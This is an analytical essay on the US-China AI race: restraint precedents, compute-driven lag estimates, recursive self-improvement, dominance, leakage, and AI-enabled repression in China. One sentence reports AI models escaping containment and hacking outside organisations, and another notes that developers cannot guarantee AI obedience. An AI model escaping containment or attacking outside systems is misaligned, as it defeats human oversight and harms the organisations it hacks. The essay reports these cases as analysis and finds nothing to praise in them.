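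Limits on nuclear testing are a closer match, because two hostile superpowers gave up something both wanted. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from a distance. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the governments couldn't agree on inspections, so they left those tests out. The superpowers continued the arms race with underground tests, and France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the air for years. A broader test ban of 1996 never came into force, but in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion. So rivals managed to limit the tests they could detect, and later a norm against testing held fairly well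 even without a binding treaty. But the superpowers agreed to limits after both had the bomb, so this precedent does little to reassure someone who thinks the first superintelligence decides everything.

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected many more cases. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) he reports that countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb was never built. Elsewhere Maas says his list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need analysis. He argues that we underestimate restraint because people remember the weapons that countries built far better than the ones they didn't build.

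That bias is real, but the list probably overstates restraint too. Maas attributes the early electric car's decline to cultural taste, when poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. Dropping a useless or impractical weapon is weak evidence that anyone would give up a useful one. Grace has the same problem and admits that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may just not be very useful. Some of their best examples are delays that caution didn't cause. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould kills bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases are good evidence against the idea that a technology arrives as soon as it can, but we can't learn much from them about one that companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on.

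Maas grants that AI lacks much of what helped countries drop technologies in the past. They found it easier to drop technologies that took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, that a single institution controlled, or that the public disliked. AI is profitable at every stage, and many organisations develop it. Public opinion of AI may have changed since he wrote. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

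Restraint is easier in one respect because AI hardware comes from very few firms, so a government that wanted to limit the largest projects could start with them. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Nvidia designs many of the chips that run AI.

Supporters of export controls already rely on the chip bottleneck. If withholding chips can hold China back for years, then AI development can be slowed, and two governments that both wanted to slow it could use the same bottleneck. It is awkward to argue both that chip controls will preserve an American lead and that nobody can delay advanced AI. A defender can reply that it is much easier to cut off a rival than one's own companies, and that China is working hard to replace the foreign firms it depends on. *Superintelligence and the Triple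 Risk of an AI Race* adds that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run. So the bottleneck makes a delay of some years look possible, but not a permanent ban.

### How a race can start from the belief in one

It isn't clear that China is racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little public sign that Beijing is trying to get there first. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the race narrative and calls it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that a race is under way. Wu's plan at Alibaba counts against both papers. So does China's open ambition to lead in AI, though wanting to lead an industry is different from racing to dominate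 the world. A government's public statements are also limited evidence of what it is doing.

Even if China isn't racing yet, American talk of a race could push it into one. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports Bessent's remarks alongside those of Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank. Gao said that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and gave this as the reason China is so committed to AI leadership. He doesn't speak for the government, but he reasons just as Bessent does, and each man could cite the other's remarks as evidence that his own country must lead.

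In Grace's game, this takes little suspicion. Suppose that a catastrophe means a loss of 100 points and that each government puts its probability at 10 percent. Each would rather hold off if the other did. But building becomes the better bet for a government once it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the other is building. At a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, that threshold rises to 50 percent. Neither government is building at first, but once one acts on its suspicion, the other sees new data centres, takes them as proof, and builds as well. Each then has good evidence that the other is building.

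Confidence about the technology can have a similar effect. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states race more readily when they are sure superintelligence is possible. People who insist that it is certain to arrive may therefore make an agreement to delay it less likely. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar point from Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that influential people's belief that technology drives history has consequences even if it is wrong.

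None of this makes the belief that somebody must lead unreasonable. The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. That fear was reasonable when the American project began, because nobody in Washington could know in 1942 that Germany's project was small and far from success, and underestimating it could have been disastrous. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had learned the truth, and the fear was no longer a good reason to continue. The Americans carried on anyway, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because of the new evidence.

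To know whether the belief in a race is reasonable now, we would need evidence of what China would do if the United States credibly offered to slow down too. China's present spending is weak evidence, because China would spend whether it wanted to dominate or feared domination. Its response to a serious offer would be better evidence. Whether the belief is reasonable also depends on who holds it. A small company can fairly treat the race as a fact, because it would probably change nothing by stopping work. The American government can't, because American companies are in front and China is reacting partly to them.

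### Inevitability as a sales pitch

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, thinks the talk of inevitability mostly serves the companies. In a 2025 text it argues that firms keep promising artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, because this attracts investment. It says the claim that another company will build AGI if one doesn't gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harm AI already causes. It also criticises people who warn of extinction, arguing that they strengthen the case for keeping AI from China by making it sound all-powerful. It cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the American government spent a billion dollars, partly from fear of Japan, and got very little.

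The Cosmos Institute has published a related complaint, under the name "technocalvinism", that treating technology as predestined frees people from blame for choosing to speed it up. The criticism is fair when someone uses inevitability as an excuse, since a person who helps bring something about is still responsible for their part in it.

The best answer to AI Now is that a claim can be useful to a company and still be true. Part of the institute's case also rested on the weakness of AI in early 2025, including a survey in which 76 percent of researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That part now looks weaker, because by September 2026 the Center for American Progress was describing AI models that had escaped containment and hacked outside organisations, which is hard to reconcile with AI Now's claim of "shallowness". Leading companies also do more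 than ask governments to stay out of the way. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an open letter in which more than 1,300 AI company employees urged Washington to back international efforts to pace AI development.

But this answer works much better for the claims that somebody will build advanced AI, and soon, than for the claim that no agreement can delay it. When a company wants to sell more AI, or an official wants to avoid regulating it, we should ask for separate evidence that restraint would fail. AI Now is right that people often use the word "inevitable" in place of that evidence.

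### Whether anybody will be clearly ahead

Even if no agreement is possible, the race could end without a clear leader. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that the United States should try to lead in AI but expects "multiple centers of power" in the coming decades. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the real race to AGI as one between mostly American companies. If several of these companies stay close to one another, an American lead over China needn't give any one of them, or the US government, a commanding position.

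A lead may also be hard to keep. The Straits Times reports that some Chinese models are nearly as powerful as American ones and much cheaper to use, and that American agencies accuse Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American systems. Copying of this kind helps a follower stay close, but it doesn't show that the follower could take the lead. The American advantage in chips and the possibility that AI will speed up its own development are reasons to think a lead could last.

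## Whether a lead becomes lasting dominance

A lead in AI becomes lasting dominance only through a series of steps. The country with more compute trains better models. Those models speed up its AI research, and the gap widens. The leader then uses its models to gain cyber, military and economic power that other countries can't resist. If any step fails, the leader may still be richer and better armed than its rivals, but it won't rule them.

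### What a compute advantage is worth in months

Anthropic argues that Chinese ingenuity can't make up for a shortage of chips, because "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". It reasons that developers find better training methods by running experiments, which also need chips.

The size of the advantage depends on what you count. Anthropic's comparison of Nvidia with Huawei gives a ratio of 25 to 1 in 2026 and 50 to 1 in 2027, but it covers only those two companies' output, and Chinese developers also use American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' figures for each country's share of existing AI supercomputers give a ratio of only 5 to 1. Anthropic also cites a study's projection of about 11 to 1 if the United States tightens its controls.

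A rough calculation converts these ratios into months. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat a model's capability as depending on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods. They cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that efficiency triples. If compute grows 4.5-fold, the product of the two grows 13.5-fold a year. A country with the latest methods but a fifth of the leader's compute is then about 7 months behind, which is how long that product takes to grow fivefold. If the country's methods are as old as its models, it is where the leader was about 13 months ago, when the leader had a fifth of its current compute. For an 11-fold advantage, the two lags are about 11 and 19 months.

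Tests of models give similar figures. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. That is roughly what the calculation gives for a fivefold gap if new methods reach China almost at once. The match may be partly coincidence, since the supercomputer shares are uncertain and cover more than training. But it suggests that American developers can't keep their methods to themselves for long, or that Chinese developers find their own.

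The calculation also makes Anthropic's goal of a 12-to-24-month lead look achievable, though the upper end would require more than chips. But a constant ratio gives a constant lead. The lead grows only if the ratio keeps widening or AI speeds up the leader's research more than its rivals'.

Much of the newer evidence compares open models, which anyone can download and run, with the leading American companies' closed models. The strongest open models in these tests are Chinese, so the comparisons are also evidence about China. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them on cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours,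 it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest estimate of the cyber lag, six to seven months in October 2026.

| Comparison | Who measured it, and when | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, overall | Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, overall | CAISI, April 2026 | About 8 months |
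| Open and closed models, overall | Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Open and closed models, overall | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber | AISI, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber | AISI, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These groups use different tests, so the small differences between rows may mean little. None of the figures looks like a runaway lead. But they cover only released models. AISI also cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American models that made unusually large jumps in cyber skill in April 2026.

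### Whether AI research can feed on itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if *a* × *b* × *c* is greater than 1, where

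- *a* is the growth in the efficiency of training methods for each unit of growth in research effort, which they put at about 1
- *b* is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index
- *c* is the number of points the index gains when methods become about 2.7 times as efficient, which they put at about 6.5.

So *b* has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass that threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

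The real figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. An effect of that size speeds up research, but the acceleration would fade unless companies kept adding chips and people.

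The gain per point has probably been rising, though, so 9 percent may not be a ceiling. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, two of the researchers behind the paper call its calibration "very loose" and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says full self-improvement is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* instead forecasts that friction will mount as companies assign more AI agents to each problem, and that progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

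The friction could come from a shortage of data, human judgement, or compute for experiments. A shortage of compute would slow the feedback and so make a runaway lead less likely, but it would also make chips more valuable, which strengthens the case for export controls.

If AI started to accelerate its own progress, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does now. If AI came to improve as much in a month as it used to in a year, a rival six months behind would be missing six years of progress at the old rate. Goldstein and Salib, who favour a truce, concede that a race of this kind has "momentum", meaning that each extra step ahead is worth more than the last. For example, having AI 5 percent better than a rival's might bring a 5 percent better chance of winning a war, and doubling that lead to 10 percent might raise the advantage to 20 percent.

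So far the feedback hasn't produced that result. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at 8 points. If each point raises research productivity by 9 percent, the leading developers should be about twice as productive as those behind, but the lag has stayed at a few months. The 9 percent estimate may be too high, or copying may cancel out much of the advantage. Anthropic complains that Chinese labs use American models to speed up their own research.

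### Turning better models into power

Cyber power would probably come first, because AI learns fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Even a short lead matters, because if the CCP had got such a model first, it could have used those bugs to break into American systems.

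AISI's tests are weaker evidence for dominance, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and followers can attack too. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, an open model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A country months behind can still do a lot of damage, which gives the leader a reason not to provoke it.

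Amodei imagines wars fought with millions or billions of armed drones controlled by powerful AI. He compares a country fighting without such AI to mice fighting humans. Anthropic expects that a government could deploy new targeting or swarm coordination skills within weeks. That is plausible for software on existing weapons, but the government would need factories and materials to make a billion drones. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may advance quickly in software and mathematics while messier work lags. If so, months of extra progress in AI needn't mean months of extra progress in weapons.

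### Whether nuclear weapons would stop it

A country with nuclear weapons can threaten to use them against anyone who tries to conquer it, however good the attacker's drones are. Amodei isn't confident that this threat would deter a country with powerful AI. He worries that AI could find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He also describes how a country could get around deterrence without disabling the weapons. It could take over another country through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Or it could attack with drones and bet that the victim wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons.

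He admits that all of this may be infeasible, but considers the stakes too high to rely on that. This is sensible for a defender, but an attacker faces the same uncertainty and needs its plan to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country hides 20 launchers and the attacker has a 98 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one survives. The chances may not be independent, since a new way of seeing through seawater could expose every submarine at once. Even then, the attacker would have to trust a method it had never tried in a war.

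The two ways around deterrence, drones and propaganda, are harder to dismiss. Drones might work because nuclear threats have never been very believable against small attacks. But an attack that threatened to conquer China or the United States wouldn't be small, and the target's leaders would have every reason to respond. Takeover by propaganda would require AI to persuade people far more reliably than any government has managed. So nuclear weapons probably make it much harder for one great power to conquer another, even with a large lead, but they don't protect the many countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them.

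Fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could also start a war, even if no country is close to gaining one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by a critic of American chip controls, warns that a government with this fear might attack its rival's data centres first, or that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the best chips are made.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

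A leading country could also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores how this might happen, and calls its analysis speculative. Today, wealth can only raise a country's growth to a limited extent, because the country can't quickly add workers. If AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output, and growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger.

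Small differences in size would then become large ones. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy of starting size *Y*₀ reaches *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*) after time *t*, where *k* is a constant, so its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. If two economies start at 60 and 40 and don't trade or share technology, the smaller will have reached only 100 when the larger reaches 600, and its share of the total will have fallen from 40 percent to 14.

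Countries trade, however, and other countries could outgrow a leader by trading with each other, so the leader needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought considers it plausible that AI would raise its share above half, because Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade with other countries would hurt them badly, since no country makes everything it needs, but an economy that doubles every year could soon recover.

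Forethought thinks the best objection is that technology spreads. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century by adopting what others had invented. AI might spread even faster, because it is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI could show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales.

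Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow everybody else, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It considers a bloc of the United States and its allies the most likely to try this, by extending today's chip controls. The conclusion assumes that AI will speed up growth dramatically, which most economists don't expect.

This creates a problem for a lead-then-share strategy, because sharing the technology spreads it, while withholding it gives other countries less reason to join. A coalition could share with its members and exclude China, but it would have to trust every member to keep the technology from reaching China, and members would depend less on the coalition's leader.

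### How a lead leaks away

Technology also spreads without the leader's consent. Anthropic lists several examples, though it does so to argue for stopping these leaks. Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because American law controls the sale of chips but not their remote use.

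Some leaks involve no wrongdoing. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time to think. Forethought argues that the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Developers also give models away, and no government can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. DW reports that Chinese firms, short of the best chips, have bet on dozens of open models that are "good enough". AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with a leading American model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

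A determined government could close some of these leaks by extending the law to foreign data centres and spending more on catching smugglers. Anthropic adds that even copying a model takes a certain amount of compute, so tighter chip controls would also limit copying. Theft may also get harder once AI does most of the research, because fewer people would know the secrets. The past few years are therefore an imperfect guide to a period in which AI companies keep their best systems private and use them mainly to build better ones.

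Chip controls will leak if they last long enough. Amodei thinks they can hold China back for a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips. For a temporary shortage to bring lasting dominance, powerful AI has to arrive within those years and speed up the leader's further progress enough to keep China behind after the shortage ends.

### If leads stay short

The evidence so far suggests that AI leads last several months before followers close them, with a real but uncertain chance that AI's effect on its own development will change this. If leads stay short, China couldn't impose a global dictatorship and the United States couldn't impose its terms on every rival, so people who fear either the CCP or American hegemony have less reason to be afraid. Neither group can fairly assume a runaway lead for the other side while dismissing the possibility for its own.

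The case for seeking the lead also weakens if leads are less likely to become dominance, because much of the benefit depends on dominance, while many of the harms occur either way. Suppose the policy makes a democratic leader 20 percentage points more likely and an authoritarian one 20 points less likely. If democratic dominance scores 60 and authoritarian dominance scores 10, the policy gains 10 points when every lead becomes dominance, but only 1 point when one lead in ten does. If accidents and hostility from the race subtract 3 points in either case, the policy is worthwhile only when the chance of dominance is above 30 percent. A short lead has some value even without dominance, mainly for cyberdefence, which would lower that threshold.

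Small countries have less reason to feel secure, because a state with no advanced chips or frontier models may have to accept terms from the United States or China even if those two are equally matched. But a country that can download a model a few months behind the frontier, and find the chips to run it, loses less by refusing to join a coalition, so it can hold out for better terms.

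## AI and repression inside China

A government can use AI against its own citizens without leading other countries in AI, because it only needs an advantage over those citizens. This harm could therefore be severe even if no country gets far ahead. It is also the best-documented part of the third premise, that an authoritarian leader in AI would use it very badly. Amodei and Anthropic predict that powerful AI would make CCP rule both harsher and harder to end, though most of the evidence is about harsher rule.

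### Why rulers need people to obey

To watch, arrest or shoot large numbers of people, a dictator needs police, informers, censors and soldiers, some of whom may refuse. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces stood aside while about 70,000 people marched, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing a few months earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The party replaced him, other officers obeyed, and soldiers killed at least several hundred people. So refusal constrains rulers only when enough people refuse at once.

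Amodei describes several ways AI could remove this check. It could read nearly all of a country's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so outright. The police would then need few informers and could act before a protest formed. A personal AI agent used for years could gradually shape its user's opinions, leaving fewer people to repress. Armed drones, numerous enough to follow every citizen, could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire.

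Officers can limit repression by refusing to shoot protesters, and AI could remove this check without replacing all of them. Suppose a city needs 10,000 officers to put down a protest, and only 3,000 of its officers would obey an order to shoot. If AI cuts the number needed to 2,000, the government can pick the most loyal ones, and the others' refusal would no longer stop the crackdown.

### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

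The most detailed account of software directing repression comes from Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch (2019) worked with a Berlin security company to reverse-engineer an app used by police there and find out what officers using it were instructed to look for. The app connects officers to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data about residents and flags people as possible threats. According to SecurityWeek, the data comes from sources including facial-recognition cameras, devices that detect nearby phones, police checkpoints, bank records and home visits. The authorities detained some of the people it flagged in political education camps. The wider campaign covered 13 million Turkic Muslims, and experts cited by the UN estimated that the camps held as many as a million people.

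This took a lot of human work. Officials visited homes, staffed checkpoints and guarded camps, and Xinjiang recruited tens of thousands of extra police in those years. The software mainly changed who decided which people were suspicious. In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) write that early versions wrongly marked some people as high risk, but that the police had orders to follow the platform unquestioningly.

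Errors of this kind are hard to avoid when police search a whole population for a few people. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of those 13 million residents is planning something the police want to stop, and that software classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It will flag about 13,000 people correctly and 130,000 wrongly. Sorting them out would take many careful investigators, but a government that doesn't worry about locking up innocent people can detain everyone on the list, so crude AI is good enough for its purposes.

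Xinjiang is strong evidence that the CCP will use AI for severe repression. It is weaker evidence that replacing human enforcers with AI would remove a check on repression, because most of the enforcers there obeyed anyway. Officers may be more willing to obey when their targets belong to a minority that the state has spent years describing as dangerous. If so, automation would make a bigger difference in a crackdown on the Han Chinese majority.

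### Whether police AI reduces protest

In *AI-tocracy* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition helps Chinese officials keep control. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of protest between 2014 and 2020. They matched these to government purchasing records, which included about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

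Officials buy surveillance technology in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the area around it) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, and purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by about 0.4.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases work, because the places that buy the most AI already have the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunderstorms helped predict whether a given prefecture would have unrest too. They compared how much the same kind of weather affected unrest in prefectures with a lot of police AI and in those with little. An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of weather that favored protest by about a quarter,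 and a similar increase in AI and cameras together cut it by more than half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect well-run local government.

The evidence is only suggestive. The one-quarter figure is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level in the main version of the test, though at 5 percent in some others. In average weather, the extra police AI was associated with only about 0.15 fewer incidents a quarter, compared with a mean of 2.4. The count also depends on news reports. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors mostly leave reports of local unrest alone, but if AI helped officials keep protests out of the news, these data would make it look as if AI had prevented them. They also don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

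A smaller finding from the study is that a year after police departments bought facial-recognition AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. We would expect this if AI were starting to replace human enforcers, but police forces that hire fewer officers are still far from being able to operate without people.

### Courts, prisons and censors since 2023

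Those data end before ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals appeared. The ASPI report is the best source on newer systems. Ryan and colleagues based it on tests of AI models, procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, and the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded it. Many of its examples come from Chinese officials and vendors describing their own systems. An announcement that a prison uses AI, for instance, is good evidence of what prison officials want but weaker evidence of what the AI can do, because officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate how well their systems work.

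The most worrying example may be a system that Shanghai prosecutors use to review cases and recommend sentences. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the system recommends prosecution, or prefers probation when it recommends prison, has to explain why and fill in an approval form. The prosecutor still makes the decision, but being more lenient than the software now takes extra paperwork and leaves a record. The software can therefore weaken the human check without replacing anybody.

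Another Shanghai system, built by the company iFlyTek, helps prosecutors and judges decide whether to detain a suspect before trial. Two academics with inside access found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but not how accurate it was or what data it used. Defendants already had little hope, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. Ryan and colleagues therefore call the new threats in the justice system a matter of "degree, not type".

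AI now does much of China's censorship, scanning posts and deleting banned ones within seconds. But companies still advertise for human reviewers with "political acumen", because software handles satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the party allows poorly. Most of these jobs pay between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Reviewers often have to report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct them, which in effect trains the software to replace the reviewers. Commercial models work badly in Uyghur and Tibetan because the market is small, so the state is paying for models that can monitor speech in those languages.

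The party also controls what AI tells the public. A national standard requires chatbots to refuse at least 95 percent of test questions on forbidden subjects. A companion set of test questions lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values. Ryan and colleagues gave Chinese and American models photographs of subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and asked what the pictures meant. The Chinese models refused or left out sensitive details more often. Some refused even when they ran on American servers, so at least part of the censorship is in the models themselves.

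In the CIVICUS interview *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), Fergus Ryan, the ASPI report's lead author, describes this as a shift from deleting information to distorting it. The interview draws on the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation. The distortion his team documented is much cruder than the propaganda Amodei fears. The models leave out the same facts for everybody, and nobody has shown that they can make a dissatisfied person loyal.

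The gap between what researchers have observed and what Amodei predicts is widest for weapons. Police in the city of Jiujiang reported in 2024 that they had more than 560 drones covering 4,200 square kilometres. They used the drones for reconnaissance, and there is no evidence that any Chinese police force has drones that can attack a crowd without a human order. Even in surveillance, where China has gone furthest, a complete list of everyone who privately disagrees with the party is still a prediction. That prediction is more believable than it was in 2019 because language models can now read ordinary conversation, which older systems mostly couldn't.

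### Whether AI could keep the party in power forever

Even with obedient drones, a ruler would still depend on other officials to run the data centres, maintain the drones and decide whose messages the AI reads. Amodei worries that in a democracy, a handful of people could operate a drone army without anybody else's cooperation. A dictator should worry about that handful too, because any of them might turn the army on him. Since 1945, coups and palace plots have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have. A ruler could use AI to watch his colleagues, but then he would have to fear whoever controlled that AI. He would escape this problem only if he could be sure the AI obeyed him alone, and developers don't yet know how to guarantee that.

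Rulers also grow old, and Xi Jinping is 73. After Mao died in 1976, his successors abandoned much of his programme within a few years, even though the police and army that had enforced it remained. AI may protect rulers from the public, but it doesn't stop a successor from wanting something different. But North Korea's ruling family has kept up extreme repression for three generations without advanced AI. Amodei also suggested in his 2024 essay that powerful AI might double the human lifespan, and a ruler could try to build his own wishes into the AI systems his successors inherit.

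Another hope is that the party will distrust AI that knows too much, but so far distrust hasn't slowed adoption much. Police need models that understand the banned jokes and forbidden history that censors don't want models to discuss, but the government can give the public one version and the police another. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In February, Hangzhou announced that it had added the model to the system that runs the city, and a county police bureau in Gansu described using DeepSeek to analyse suspects' movements. By March, the prison authority in Fujian was using it to profile inmates. Leaders might be much more reluctant to let AI command armed force than to use it for analysis and advice, as in these cases, because a single system that was hacked or didn't follow orders could do what would otherwise take a mutiny.

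Frightened people also tend to hide what they think, which could leave a ruler badly informed however much data he has. AI might help by inferring opinions from what people do instead of what they say. But the officials who build or train the system would still have the same reasons to keep bad news from him.

Chinese citizens will have AI too. They can download open models, and they are good at inventing euphemisms to get around censorship. Chinese engineers who work on censorship have compared it to Whac-a-Mole. But people who want to organise a protest have to reach one another, usually on platforms that the state supervises. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, sells companies a tool that can check even workplace group chats for prohibited content. A capable model on a home computer doesn't help much if the police can see whom its owner talks to. AI will therefore probably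 make a popular revolt less likely, but there is much less reason to think it would prevent a split among the country's leaders.

### How much depends on who leads

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) testified to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic that AI leadership would shape whether AI promotes democracy or "authoritarianism and social repression". That may be true of countries that import their AI, but it is much less convincing for China itself. The IJOP was already sorting people for detention in 2018, with technology that is primitive by today's standards. The US government put iFlyTek on a trade blacklist in 2019 over its role in Xinjiang, but in 2024 the company's language model was in use at 89 Chinese courts, prosecutors' offices and other judicial bodies. Anthropic says that the CCP already uses AI to censor and repress, in a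 paper that puts Chinese developers behind American ones.

Military power is relative, so an army with the second-best AI may lose to one with the best. Protesters have no army or frontier AI company, so second-best AI can still be good enough for the police to find them. A longer American lead would therefore mostly delay the harm. If Chinese models are about 7 months behind and the United States extends that gap to 24 months, the Chinese police will get any given capability 17 months later than they otherwise would. Even in Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, Chinese models would be about as capable as the best American models of 2026 or 2027, which are far better than anything the police had when ASPI did its research.

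Chip shortages might limit how widely the state can use its models, but text is cheap to monitor. If 1.4 billion people each produced 7,000 tokens of writing and speech a day, and a small model processed a million tokens for 10 cents, reading all of it would cost about $1 million a day, which China could easily afford. Analysing every camera feed, or running a persuasive personal agent for each citizen, would take far more computing power, so export controls could hold back those uses for longer.

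A Western lead could also help if democracies used it to make Beijing change its behaviour. Amodei thinks his coalition could limit autocracies' "AI totalitarian abuses", and he wants an international taboo under which the worst uses would count as crimes against humanity. He doesn't explain how a coalition would stop a nuclear-armed state from spying on its own people. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The CCP already justifies repression by pointing to foreign subversion, and such operations would make that excuse more believable.

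Repression may even help China compete. Beraja and colleagues found that companies produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49 percent, in the two years after winning their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Many of these products were commercial, and the companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. A strong AI industry and harsh policing can therefore go together in China partly because police spending builds up the industry, so we can't infer from the connection that a weaker industry would mean gentler policing.

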